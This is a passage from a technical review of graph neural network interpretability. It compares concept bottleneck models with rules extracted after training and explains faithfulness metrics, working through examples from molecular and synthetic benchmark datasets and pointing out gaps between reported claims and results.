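| Grid-House | 55.4 | 55.5 | 63.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 77.4 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| Reddit-Binary | 87.6 | 84.8 | 73.0 |

The paper claims that the mixed version beats the GCN on all synthetic datasets, but it does worse on BA-Community and Grid-House, and very slightly worse on House-Colour. The GCN in the comparison also isn't the usual one, because Magister and Liò inserted the same softmax into it to extract concepts.

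Relational concept bottleneck models, an earlier design, were more accurate on all five node datasets, reaching 92.2% on BA-Community. But they compute their concepts from the output of two ordinary GCN layers, which remain opaque.

In the second pure layer for BA-Shapes, for example, a node at the bottom of a house receives messages from two neighbours in the house, with attention weights of 0.48 and 0.34, and one outside it, with a weight of 0.18. These weights look sensible, but attention contributes little in this layer because γ is only 0.10. It adds 0.048, 0.034 and 0.018 to the weights of the three messages, while the structural part for two nodes with four connections each would be 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. All three neighbours also have the same concept code, although one isn't in a house. Magister and Liò advise reading the attention scores with care, and add that researchers dispute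 whether attention explains a model's decisions at all.

The concept codes also leave out part of what the pure network uses. A decision tree that predicts the class from the last layer's concepts reached 84.6% on BA-Shapes, while the network reached 98.7%. If the tree received only the rounded codes, most of the 14-point gap probably comes from information in the decimals that rounding removed, a kind of concept leakage also seen in image models.

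Looking at every layer can still reveal concepts that a final concept layer would miss. In a three-layer network for Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, Magister and Liò found a cluster for the NO₂ group, a known sign that a molecule may cause mutations, in the second layer but not in the third. They suggest that the third layer's larger neighbourhood obscured it. The limitation they stress most is that repeated softmax can lose information and make training harder, though they saw no such problem in their experiments.

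### Phrases from a language model

A person has to name the clusters. For graphs whose nodes contain text, Han and colleagues start with names instead and use a language model at two stages.

Han and colleagues first trained an encoder that places graphs and phrases in the same vector space. They gave GPT-3.5 the text of a node and up to 20 of its neighbours, and had it list ten concepts in that text. They did this for 1,000 nodes in each of five networks. They then trained a GCN to give each neighbourhood a vector close to those of its ten concepts and far from those of other concepts. An existing text model, which was kept fixed, produced the vectors for the phrases.

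For a new dataset, GPT-3.5 lists keywords for each class, based on a description of the dataset, and important concepts in sample neighbourhoods. Filters then remove phrases of more than ten tokens (words or parts of words), near-duplicates, and phrases too similar to a class name. Training assigns each remaining phrase a gate between 0 and 1, with a penalty that pushes the gates towards zero. The 30 phrases with the highest gates become the concepts.

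The score of a phrase is the cosine between its vector and the neighbourhood's vector. A small multi-layer network predicts the class from the 30 scores, so phrases don't each have a single weight, as concepts do in GCBM. The encoder stays fixed while the classifier learns, as in sequential training.

On ordinary data splits, the bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat. Its macro F1 score, which weights all classes equally, was 70.5% on the citation network Cora, compared with 74.6% for the best ordinary GNN, and 68.8% compared with 73.0% on the Wikipedia network WikiCS. On two social networks, no method did much better than guessing. The highest balanced accuracy, the average share of correct predictions per class, was 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

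Han and colleagues also made some classes more common in training than in testing. Their model did not always beat ordinary GNNs under this shift, although they report that it consistently did. With a mild shift, its balanced accuracy on the citation network Citeseer was 65.5%, against 60.6% for the best ordinary GNN, but on Cora it was 63.0%, against 64.0%. With a stronger shift, an ordinary GNN did best on WikiCS.

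Han and colleagues' test for leakage is more informative than the random-concept test of Niu and colleagues. Han's team replaced the phrases with meaningless number words such as "99" and varied how many there were. The number words did much worse than the real phrases when there were few concepts. They did almost as well on ordinary splits when there were many, but failed at every size when the class distribution shifted. As with the 64 labels in GCBM-E, a long list can describe the whole vector whatever the names mean, so good results with a short list are better evidence that the meanings matter. Han and colleagues recommend 30 to 50 concepts.

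The experiment measures how well the model predicts classes but doesn't test whether a phrase fits a particular node. Someone who knows the field can check the fit by reading the text. In one example from Cora, they could confirm or reject the encoder's link between a paper and the phrases "Hidden Markov Models" and "Bayesian Inference". But no program can compute the right answer from the graph, and there is no natural cosine threshold above which a phrase applies. If GPT-3.5 misread a neighbourhood, the encoder learned the mistake as a label.

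The phrases may also be too close to the class names. GPT-3.5 had the class names when it proposed the phrases, and the filter removes only those with a similarity above 0.85. "Genetic Programming", another concept for Cora, is close to the class "Genetic Algorithms", so an explanation that cites it nearly restates the prediction.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the proposed concepts and on how well the encoder links graphs to phrases. They have tried it only on graphs with text and leave molecules to future work.

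### Computed properties of molecules

For molecules, the language model's role can be much smaller. In *GlassMol* (2026), Rivera, Wang and colleagues use RDKit, a free chemistry program, to compute about 200 properties of each molecule. These include counts of chemical groups, surface area, and LogP, an estimate of how readily the substance dissolves in fat rather than water. GPT-4 then picks the 40 most relevant properties, given only the list and a description of the task, such as predicting liver injury.

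The language model only chooses the concepts. RDKit computes their values, so anyone who runs it on the same molecule gets the same 40 values. A poor choice of concepts can leave out something useful or include something irrelevant, but it can't make the values wrong. Llama-3-70B, an open model, chose concepts about as well as GPT-4, while random choices did clearly worse.

The rest of the method resembles GCBM, training a GNN and a linear layer together and weighting the classification error and the concept error equally. Rivera and colleagues also built a version that replaces the GNN with a small language model for chemical formulas.

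They compared each version with a control that had the same architecture but no concept layer or concept error. Niu and colleagues did not run this control. Over five runs on each of 13 datasets, the GNN version had a higher AUC than its control on nine datasets, an equal AUC on one and a lower AUC on three.

| Dataset | Ordinary GNN | GlassMol |
|---|---|---|
| HIA (absorption in the gut) | 0.768 | 0.867 |
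| CYP2D6 (blocking a liver enzyme) | 0.802 | 0.843 |
| DILI (liver injury) | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| AMES (mutations) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Pgp (blocking a transport protein) | 0.899 | 0.861 |
| Bioavailability | 0.615 | 0.572 |
| hERG (blocking a heart ion channel) | 0.790 | 0.695 |

The average gain over all 13 datasets was 0.012. (The paper reports averages of 0.766 and 0.778, but averaging its rows gives 0.759 and 0.770.) With the chemical language model, the bottleneck version did better on every dataset, by 0.057 on average.

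Rivera and colleagues write that the gains are largest for toxicity, but their results show the opposite. The GNN version lost 0.021 on average on the three toxicity datasets and gained 0.021 on the ten others. The language model version gained 0.042 on the toxicity datasets and 0.062 on the others. The largest loss was on hERG, where missing a dangerous molecule could be especially harmful because drugs that block the hERG channel can disturb the heartbeat.

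Two of their other experiments leave open whether the scores measure the concepts they are named after. When they added random noise to the concept labels, accuracy hardly fell. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the same result would occur if the model's predictions didn't depend much on correct concept values. Replacing the predicted values with RDKit's exact ones would help settle this, as it would for GCBM.

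They also examined two molecules and found that the most important chemical groups matched those highlighted by TopoPool. They call TopoPool's groups the ground truth, but TopoPool is another learned model, so the match doesn't show that either model is right.

These molecules also show that a label can be reproducible and still have a misleading name. GlassMol attributed part of its prediction for the drug mitomycin C to a piperazine group, a six-membered ring with two nitrogens opposite each other. Mitomycin C has no ordinary piperazine ring, but it does have a three-membered ring fused to a five-membered one. The path around the outside of the two rings has six atoms, with nitrogens in the same positions as in piperazine. A simple search pattern for piperazine would match this path, which probably explains the label. A chemist can discover such an error by looking up the pattern, but can't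 check a cluster or a cosine similarity in a comparable way.

The limits of message passing also apply to any ring concepts that RDKit supplies. Rivera and colleagues warn that a low weight on the concept error makes the scores less interpretable, and they found little benefit from more than 40 concepts. They don't otherwise discuss limitations.

### Concepts as controls for generating molecules

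If a concept score controls a substructure, changing the score should change the molecule. Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026) tested this in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, using a network that generates molecules instead of classifying them. They describe the work as ongoing.

Balaji and colleagues started with a graph variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a molecule into a vector, and its decoder turns a vector back into a molecule. After training, the decoder can generate new molecules from random vectors. They inserted a concept layer between the vector and the decoder, so every molecule has to pass through its concept scores.

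The concepts are MACCS keys, a standard list of yes-or-no questions about a molecule, such as whether it has a four-membered ring. RDKit computes the answers automatically. The researchers used sets of 10 and 35 keys, in two variants. One contains keys present in roughly half of the molecules, and the other also avoids keys that correlate with each other. The training data came from QM9, which contains about 134,000 molecules with at most nine non-hydrogen atoms.

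They measured quality with the Fréchet ChemNet distance (FCD), which is low if the generated molecules as a group resemble real ones. They measured control by switching on one concept at a time in 1,000 molecules that lacked it. The comparison model has no bottleneck but receives the desired concepts as an extra input. A model with neither the bottleneck nor the extra input had an FCD of 6.60.

| Concepts | FCD | Concept appears: bottleneck | Concept appears: extra input | Other concepts unchanged: bottleneck | Other concepts unchanged: extra input |
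|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 balanced | 5.28 | 32.0% | 16.1% | 54.8% | 78.2% |
| 10 uncorrelated | 4.99 | 32.5% | 25.1% | 62.9% | 75.3% |
| 35 balanced | 4.49 | 17.8% | 15.4% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| 35 uncorrelated | 6.14 | 13.5% | 15.1% | 72.7% | 79.0% |

The bottleneck lowered the FCD in all four cases and had small, mixed effects on how many molecules were chemically valid and how many were distinct. It gave poor control over which substructures appeared. Even in the best case, only about a third of attempts produced the requested substructure, and the bottleneck changed more of the other concepts than the comparison model did.

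Some attempts fail because the requested concepts contradict each other, as when "four-membered ring" is switched on for a molecule with no rings but "ring" is left off. Balaji and colleagues therefore also tried changing the scores to the nearest combination in the training data that includes the desired concept. With 35 balanced concepts, this raised the bottleneck's success rate from 17.8% to 31.5%, compared with 24.7% for the extra-input model. The bottleneck now did better on all four concept sets, but most attempts to add a substructure still failed. An attempt also counted as a failure if the new molecule was chemically invalid, as were about 30% of the molecules that the bottleneck models generated freely.

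Even without any intervention, the scores matched the generated molecules' actual keys only 62 to 71% of the time, and guessing would give about 50% for balanced keys. A separate network, trained afterwards to predict the keys from an ordinary autoencoder's vector, did better on all four concept sets, with 64 to 77%, so forcing the molecule through named scores evidently didn't make those scores accurate.

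Balaji and colleagues suspect concept leakage, which they attribute to the simple network that computes the scores. They didn't measure leakage, and the low accuracy of the scores could also mean that the network is bad at predicting concepts. They plan to switch to concept embedding models, but these leak heavily on images, so the change might improve control without making the concepts more accurate.

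### How the concept sources compare

| Concept source | Need for labels | Level | What a reader can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand (Georgiev and colleagues) | yes, computed by running the algorithm | node or edge | every concept value, and the formula against a textbook |
| Mined subtrees (Niu and colleagues) | yes, computed from counts or learned vectors | graph | whether a subtree is present; the learned labels only with the trained language model |
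| Clusters (Magister and colleagues) | no | node, averaged for graphs | whether the examples in a cluster look alike |
| Clusters in every round (Magister and Liò) | no | node, in each layer | the same, and how much weight each neighbour's message had |
| Phrases (Han and colleagues) | yes, written by a language model for the encoder's training | text about a node's neighbourhood | whether a phrase fits the text, by human judgement |
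| Chemical properties (Rivera and colleagues) | yes, computed by RDKit | graph | every label, and the pattern or formula behind it |
| MACCS keys (Balaji and colleagues) | yes, computed by RDKit | graph | every label, and whether a changed score changes the molecule |

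## How do built-in bottlenecks compare with rules extracted after training?

A built-in bottleneck shows exactly how a new network turns concept scores into a class, whereas a post hoc rule can describe an existing network, but only approximately. Niu and colleagues object that post hoc rules are surrogates that may miss what the network does, and that they can't show how much each concept contributes. The first objection is sound, although a bottleneck may also miss what the network does outside the step from concept scores to class. The second applies to the two methods Niu and colleagues name, but not to post hoc methods in general.

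### GLGExplainer: a formula over clusters of local explanations

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* introduced GLGExplainer in 2022. GLGExplainer starts from a trained GNN and a local explainer, which marks the part of a single graph that mattered most for the GNN's prediction.

1. The local explainer (PGExplainer in the experiments) gives every edge of a graph a weight. The edges above a cut-off form one or more connected pieces.
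2. A second, smaller GNN turns each piece into a vector.
3. The method learns a few prototype vectors and assigns each piece to the nearest one. All the pieces assigned to one prototype make up a concept.
4. A logic explained network receives the list of concepts found in each graph, learns to predict the class that the original GNN chose, and yields a Boolean formula for each class.

GLGExplainer's developers tested it on three datasets. They built one of them, BAMultiShapes, which has 1,000 random graphs with up to three attached shapes (a house, a grid and a wheel). Graphs with exactly two of the shapes belong to class 1, and the rest belong to class 0. The other two were Mutagenicity and a set of 1,760 hospital contact networks, each centred on a doctor or a nurse whose role the GNN had to predict. On test graphs, GLGExplainer matched the GNN's predictions 96% of the time on BAMultiShapes,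 81% on Mutagenicity and 85% on the hospital networks.

The Mutagenicity formula has only two concepts, the NO₂ group and "others", and amounts to "mutagenic if the local explanation includes NO₂". On BAMultiShapes, the formula put graphs with all three shapes in class 1. This contradicts the dataset's labels but accurately reflects the GNN, which had misclassified every such graph in the training data.

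The formula only worked when the method assigned each piece to a single prototype. When the developers passed on the exact similarities instead, the logic network still matched the GNN, but the extracted formula's agreement fell by more than half. The exact similarities contained information that the formula could not express, as in a leaky concept bottleneck. The formula also depends on the local explainer, PGExplainer. If PGExplainer highlights parts of the graphs with no clear relation to the class, no formula over those parts can reproduce the predictions.

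### GraphTrail: concepts chosen by Shapley value

Armgaan and colleagues' GraphTrail (2024) needs no local explainer. Its candidate concepts are trees formed by unfolding the neighbourhoods of nodes, the same kind that Niu and colleagues use. GraphTrail ranks them by Shapley value, which is a concept's average effect on the network's output when concepts are added in random order. It then searches for a Boolean formula over the top-ranked trees that matches the network's predictions.

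Suppose a network gives a class a probability of 0.5 with neither of two concepts present, 0.6 with only A, 0.5 with only B and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.1 when added first and 0.4 when added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. B adds nothing when added first and 0.3 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. GCBM's information gain can miss a concept like B that matters only in combination. It also measures how concepts relate to the true classes, while Shapley values measure their effects on the network's output.

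GraphTrail's output could be a formula such as "(tree 1 XOR tree 2) AND NOT tree 3" (an invented example), along with a drawing of each tree. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined such drawings for Mutagenicity in *LogicXGNN*. GraphTrail's formula had a fidelity of 66% when they measured it on the abstract concepts, but none of the drawn subgraphs was chemically valid or occurred in the dataset, so the explanation would not have given a chemist any substructure to look for in a molecule.

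### Naming the neurons of a trained network

*Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, AAAI 2023) describes the network's individual neurons instead of fitting a second model to its predictions. A neuron here is one entry of the node vectors, so it has a value at every node. The researchers supply simple concepts such as "is an oxygen" or "is next to a carbon". A beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step, then combines these concepts with AND, OR and NOT to find the best description of each neuron.

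The score of a description is its overlap with the neuron's active nodes, multiplied by the share of the neuron's total activation that the description covers. For example, suppose a description is true of four nodes, the neuron is active at five, and three nodes are in both groups. The two groups together contain six nodes, so the overlap is 3/6. If the three shared nodes account for 80% of the activation, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

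In a network trained on MUTAG, one neuron responded to NO₂ groups and another to carbon rings, though the ring label needs the same caution as GCBM's purine ring. In a network that sorts collaborations between film actors by genre, one neuron was active for nodes with at most 7 neighbours and favoured action films, while another was active for nodes with at most 5 and favoured romance. Many neurons in this network matched their descriptions perfectly.

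The result is a list of described neurons for each class, with no formula for predicting the class, so there is no agreement rate to compare with GLGExplainer's. The list can also be repetitive. In the MUTAG network, at least three neurons detected roughly the same NO₂ group. Xuanyuan and colleagues found that longer training made neurons harder to describe, even after accuracy had stopped improving.

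Neuron analysis looks for concept names that fit a network's units after training, whereas a concept bottleneck trains its units to match names chosen beforehand.

### TreeX: weighted rules that rebuild the network's scores

The methods described so far explain which class a network chooses. TreeX is also meant to reproduce the network's logits, the class scores before they are converted to probabilities. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2026) replaces only the pooling step between the network's message-passing layers and its final classifier.

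1. Within each graph, TreeX groups nodes with similar vectors. For each group, it keeps the edges that appear in the neighbourhoods of many of the group's nodes. The resulting subgraph is a local concept, and the average of the node vectors represents it.
2. It clusters the local concepts of all training graphs into 6 to 30 global concepts, and draws each one using a typical member.
3. For each class, it learns rules that join several conditions by AND. Each condition is an OR of at most two concepts, which the rule can require to be present or absent.
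4. It merges the rules for all classes into one bank and computes a vector for each rule from the vectors of its concepts, reversing the sign for absent concepts.
5. It learns one weight per rule. For a given graph, it adds up the weighted vectors of the active rules and passes the sum to the original classifier. Training adjusts the weights until the resulting logits are as close as possible to the network's own.

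One rule for BAMultiShapes simplifies to "a house AND (a wheel OR a grid)" and favours class 1. Lu and colleagues say that this matches the definition of class 1, but the rule also holds for graphs with all three shapes, which belong to class 0. The model needs other rules in the bank to classify those graphs correctly, so reading a single rule from a weighted bank can be misleading.

How closely the reconstructed probabilities match the network's depends on the dataset. On three two-class datasets, BAMultiShapes, Mutagenicity and NCI1 (molecules tested against lung cancer cells), they differed by an average of 20, 21 and 25 percentage points, respectively. On a simpler dataset, where the GNN only had to distinguish a house from a five-node ring, the average difference was 3 points. Lu and colleagues call the reconstruction faithful on all four datasets, but this overstates how well it matches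 the network on the two molecular ones.

### How often do the rules agree with the network?

Geng and colleagues argue that a test should use the subgraphs that people see. Their method, LogicXGNN, describes each node by the shape of its neighbourhood and by which key entries of its vector exceed a threshold. A decision tree then turns these descriptions into rules. In a small worked example, the resulting rule is "class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours".

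Lu and colleagues compared TreeX with the results that Geng and colleagues had published. The table shows the percentage of predictions in which each set of rules chose the same class as the network.

| Method | BAMultiShapes | Mutagenicity | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | 31.1 ± 5.8 | 39.0 ± 3.0 | 9.6 ± 7.8 |
| GraphTrail | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 65.9 ± 3.8 | 60.0 ± 4.9 |
| LogicXGNN | 82.7 ± 0.6 | 81.4 ± 2.1 | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
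| TreeX | 89.0 ± 4.6 | 80.4 ± 8.4 | 74.2 ± 2.2 |

GLGExplainer's scores are far below its original 96% and 81%, and below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Scores can fall below 50% because the test counts a prediction only if the graph satisfies the rule for exactly one class. On most NCI1 graphs, GLGExplainer's drawn concepts probably satisfied neither rule or both.

The comparison needs care because Geng and colleagues designed both the test and one of the methods in it. GraphTrail's 65.9% on Mutagenicity also matches the 66% they give as its score on abstract concepts, so that row may not measure the drawn subgraphs at all. Lu and colleagues copied the older results, so TreeX may have explained different networks, and on different computers, than the older methods did. This matters for their claim that TreeX is up to 20 times faster than LogicXGNN (about 30 seconds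 against 610 on Mutagenicity). GraphTrail took more than five hours on the same dataset, and hardware alone probably can't explain a gap that large.

TreeX and LogicXGNN match the network's predictions about equally often on the two molecular datasets. Even these newer methods give a different prediction from the network for about one molecule in five in Mutagenicity and one in four in NCI1.

### Can post hoc rules weigh their concepts?

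The Boolean formulas of GLGExplainer and GraphTrail contain no weights, so Niu and colleagues are right about those. But Xuanyuan and colleagues had already reported a weight for each neuron and class, taken directly from the trained network's last layer. They found, for example, that carbon-ring neurons usually contributed much more to the MUTAG predictions than other neurons. TreeX is another counterexample, though its current version is also from 2026, so Niu and colleagues may not have seen it.

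TreeX's weights are harder to interpret than those of a linear bottleneck. Lu and colleagues list rules for a synthetic dataset with four classes: graphs with a house, with a five-node ring, with both, and with neither. P2, P3, P5 and P7 are learned concepts. The last four columns show how much each rule raised or lowered the class logits on average in the training graphs where it was active.

| Rule | Weight | House | Ring | Both | Neither |
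|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (P5 OR NOT P3) AND (P2 OR P5) AND (P5 OR P7) | 0.361 | −0.59 | −1.14 | +2.75 | −2.69 |
| P2 AND NOT P7 | 0.059 | +3.09 | −3.12 | +1.26 | −1.85 |
| NOT P2 AND NOT P5 AND NOT P7 | 0.063 | −1.77 | −1.28 | −3.73 | +3.57 |

The top rule's weight is about six times as large as the others, but its largest effect is smaller because TreeX multiplies each weight by how fully the graph satisfies the rule. According to the published averages, graphs satisfied the top rule only about 15% when it was active, but satisfied the bottom rule completely. The final classifier also has two layers, so the effect of removing two rules may not equal the sum of their separate effects. In GCBM, by contrast, a concept's contribution to a class is always its weight times its score.

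The effects in the table describe TreeX's reconstruction. Removing a rule changes the reconstructed logits, but the original network has no such rule to remove. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment doesn't measure fidelity to the original network.

A version of TreeX without rules, which gave each concept a weight and added up the concept vectors, was much less accurate on all five datasets. On the four-class dataset, for instance, its probability match was 51%, compared with 92% for full TreeX. This seems to be only weak evidence against soft rules, because the version without rules also did badly on the house-or-ring dataset (64% against 97%), where a weighted sum should be enough. The problem may be that it used a single weight per concept for all classes. GCBM has a separate weight for each concept and class.

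### A network that ranks nodes by degree

Some networks follow a principle that no short Boolean formula would capture. *Learning to Rank* (Shoham, Haber and colleagues, 2026) studied GNNs that look for the largest clique in a graph, the largest group of nodes all connected to each other. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

The network gives each node a score between 0 and 1. It is trained without solved examples, using a loss that falls when two connected nodes both have high scores and rises when two unconnected nodes do. A separate procedure, the decoder, then turns the scores into a clique. The usual decoder, top-k, goes through the nodes from the highest score to the lowest.

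To find out what the network had learned, Shoham and colleagues reduced the node vectors to the single direction in which they varied most, which accounted for over 95% of the variation. On synthetic graphs, the order of the nodes along this direction had a correlation of 1.0 with both their order by degree (number of neighbours) and their order by final score, so counting neighbours would give practically the same ranking. On six collections of real networks, the last layer's correlation with degree was between 0.86 and 0.92, so factors other than degree may also have had an influence.

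This suggests a better decoder, which removes the lowest-ranked node, recomputes the ranking and repeats until a clique remains. Suppose nodes A, B, C and D form a clique, and a hub H is connected to A and to four nodes that have no other neighbours. H has degree 5, A has 4, and B, C and D have 3 each. Picking the top four by degree selects H, which isn't in the clique. The better decoder first removes H's four other neighbours, which lowers H's degree to 1. It then removes H, leaving A, B, C and D.

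The alternative, least-probable removal, was already known from classical algorithms. Shoham and colleagues applied it to the network's scores and measured the size of the clique it found as a fraction of the largest clique's size.

| Graphs | Top-k | Least-probable removal |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Hard | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Real networks, average | 0.81 | 0.96 |

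The researchers had set the boundaries between easy, medium and hard cases with classical heuristics, without a GNN. The network succeeded and failed where ranking nodes by degree would. This supports the explanation more strongly than the improvement alone, because repeated removal could also help a network that ranks nodes by something else.

The same network could also solve sparse PCA, a statistical problem of finding which variables in a large table share a hidden signal. In that problem, the row sums of a covariance matrix correspond to node degrees. A network that had learned something specific to cliques would be unlikely to transfer this way.

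This study explains how a network gets from a graph to its scores, which a concept bottleneck does not explain. But it worked because the researchers thought to compare the vectors with degree, and because the task had well-understood heuristics to compare with. No similar list of heuristics exists for predicting whether a molecule blocks an enzyme.

### Are built-in explanations better?

The agreement rates justify Niu and colleagues' concern about surrogates. If a rule disagrees with the network on one molecule in five, a person can't rely on the rule to predict the network's output for a new molecule, especially an unusual one. Even perfect agreement on a test set wouldn't prove that the network follows the rule.

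A bottleneck avoids this problem only in its last step, because the GIN that computes the concept scores is still opaque. Post hoc methods also leave part of the process unexplained. GLGExplainer relies on a second GNN to sort pieces of graphs into concepts, and TreeX groups vectors from message-passing layers without explaining those layers.

GCBM-E's weights explain GCBM-E, which is a different network from the GIN. Niu and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.6% for GIN and 86.1% for GCBM-E on DHFR. With two classes, the models disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so they could disagree on 3.5% to 31.3% of the molecules. Using GCBM-E's weights to explain the GIN would therefore make GCBM-E a surrogate too, and nobody has measured how often the two models agree.

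One could measure it by training a bottleneck to predict the GIN's outputs instead of the true classes. This would produce a post hoc explanation with weights for every concept.

Niu and colleagues also compare GCBM-E's accuracy on DHFR with GraphTrail's 77.2%. This comparison is relevant to someone choosing a classifier, but someone explaining an existing network needs to know how often GraphTrail agrees with that network, including on molecules the network gets wrong.

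The bottleneck's designers also choose the form of its rule. Niu and colleagues write that their layer "enforces" a soft rule. GCBM adds up evidence from separate concepts because it was designed to, so this behavior doesn't show that GNNs generally work this way.

BAMultiShapes shows why the form matters. A weighted sum of presence indicators can't express "exactly two of three" or "exactly one of two". If it puts graphs with one shape in class 0 and graphs with two in class 1, the average weight of a shape must be positive, so graphs with all three shapes are also put in class 1. A Boolean formula can express "exactly two".

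The network that GLGExplainer examined made the same mistake, so a weighted sum could have described it well. The GNN that Lu and colleagues trained on BAMultiShapes classified every training and test graph correctly, and a weighted sum of the three shapes could not have reproduced its predictions. Which kind of rule fits depends on the network, and a method that allows only one kind can't show that the other fits better.

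### Auditing an existing model and building a new one

A post hoc method is the right choice for auditing a network already in use, because replacing the network would change what is being audited. TreeX and LogicXGNN are better starting points than GLGExplainer or GraphTrail. An auditor should report how often the rules agree with the network on graphs that weren't used to fit the rules, and look closely at the graphs where they disagree. Neuron analysis can complement these methods by showing what the network detects, including features that don't appear in any rule.

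The advantage of building a bottleneck into a new model is that people can correct a concept score and see the prediction change. A bottleneck suits tasks where a program can compute reliable concept labels and a weighted sum or short formula over those concepts is accurate enough.

Researchers could also combine the two approaches by using Xuanyuan and colleagues' search to describe the neurons of the GIN inside a trained GCBM. These descriptions could show whether the neurons that feed the "purine ring" score respond to atoms in purine rings.

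## How can the faithfulness of a graph explanation be tested?

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the graph and see how the network's prediction responds. If an explanation attributes a prediction to a purine ring, changing the ring should change the prediction, and changing the rest of the molecule should not. Most published tests work this way, but they differ in what they change and how they measure the effect, and an explanation can pass or fail depending on these choices.

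### Sufficiency and necessity

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation that consists of part of the graph as strictly faithful if it is both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary. It is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph changes the network's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation changes the output.

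Nobody can try every change, so practical scores use a sample. If d is the distance between the network's outputs for the original graph and for a changed one, then

sufficiency = exp(−average d over changes outside the explanation)
necessity = 1 − exp(−average d over changes inside the explanation)
faithfulness = 2 × sufficiency × necessity / (sufficiency + necessity).

The exponential converts any distance into a number between 0 and 1. The last line is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which stays close to the lower of the two. If sufficiency is 0.9 and necessity is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5.

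The older fidelity scores each make one drastic change to the graph. Fid− keeps only the explanation, Fid+ deletes it, and both measure how much the output changes. A good explanation therefore has a low Fid− and a high Fid+. The signs are easy to misread, and scores with the same name may measure different quantities. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the change can be measured in accuracy or in predicted probability. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for comparing explanation methods, also identifies some earlier papers that use a different name for the same procedure.

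### The scores on one small graph

The ring of three carbons with an oxygen attached has four bonds. Suppose a network gives class 1 a probability of 0.1, plus 0.5 if the carbon–oxygen bond is present, plus 0.1 for each carbon–carbon bond. The intact molecule gets 0.9. An explanation attributes this to the carbon–oxygen bond and one carbon–carbon bond next to it. (The network and the explanation are invented.)

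| Change to the molecule | Probability of class 1 | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fid−) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Delete the explanation (Fid+) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Delete one random bond outside the explanation | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Delete one random bond inside the explanation | 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.3 on average |

If only single deletions are allowed, sufficiency is exp(−0.1), or 0.90, and necessity is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 0.26. Their harmonic mean is 0.40.

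The same explanation gets different results under other scores. If d only records whether the predicted class changes, no deletion outside the explanation changes it, but one of the two deletions inside does. Sufficiency is then 1, necessity is 0.39 and faithfulness is 0.56. Two other scores, the probability of sufficiency and the probability of necessity, also depend only on the predicted class. When an explanation simply includes or excludes each bond, they test what happens when only the explanation is kept and when all of it is deleted. Here the class stays the same in the first case and changes in the second, so both scores are perfect.

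*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) uses two more scores to judge explanations of how simulated robots coordinate. The first is Fid+ minus Fid−, which is 0.4 in the example. The second, unfaithfulness, is 1 − exp(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output for the whole graph and the output for the explanation alone. Unfaithfulness is 0.11 in the example, and lower is better.

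An explanation that includes all four bonds would do better on both fidelity scores, with a Fid− of 0 and a Fid+ of 0.8, but it wouldn't show a chemist which bonds matter. Because the full input always counts as faithful, *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, also considers an explanation's size.

### Scores that overlook irrelevant edges

The usual necessity scores take too little account of an explanation's size. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues show this with a chain of nodes and a one-layer GNN. The prediction for the first node can depend only on that node and its neighbour, so only the edge between them is relevant. Fid+ deletes the whole explanation, which isolates the first node whether the explanation contains only that edge or the entire chain, so the score is the same. Deleting each edge of the explanation with a fixed probability doesn't help, because the chance of deleting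 the relevant edge doesn't depend on how many irrelevant edges the explanation contains.

Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges, based on the average graph size in the dataset. If one edge is deleted, the relevant edge is removed in half of the trials when the explanation has two edges, but in only a tenth when it has ten. They tested both approaches on explanations from GSAT, a GNN that selects a subgraph and classifies from it. When they enlarged the explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the score with random deletions rose from 18 to 21, while the score with a fixed number of deletions fell from 54 to 34.

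The choice of changes can also reverse a ranking. In one comparison of GSAT with another network, LECI, LECI's explanations had the higher sufficiency, 81 against 78, when the changes included swapping the rest of the graph for that of a different graph. With random edge deletions alone, GSAT's explanations scored higher, 84 against 82. These gaps are small, but Azzolin, Longa and colleagues also prove that two choices of changes can give scores that differ by as much as the scale allows. They conclude that a bank that certifies its explanations as faithful must disclose which changes it tested.

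Strict faithfulness is not a sensible goal for every network. For an injective GNN, one that gives different outputs for different inputs, a perfectly faithful explanation is provably completely uninformative. Any change to the input alters the output, so the explanation has to include everything the network uses as input. GIN is designed to be as injective as message passing allows. A strictly sufficient explanation of a GIN's exact concept scores would therefore tend to be the whole molecule, even if one ring accounts for nearly all of each score.

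### Altered graphs may be unlike anything in the training data

A changed prediction doesn't prove that the network used the deleted part. A GIN adds up node vectors, so deleting 10 of a molecule's 25 atoms shrinks the sum regardless of which atoms they are. If every training molecule had at least 20 atoms, the network never learned to classify a sum that small, and its prediction may be arbitrary. Fid+ would then be high for almost any large part of the molecule. Fid− has the same problem, because a ring on its own may be just as unlike the training molecules. Deleting another part of equal size would be a useful control.

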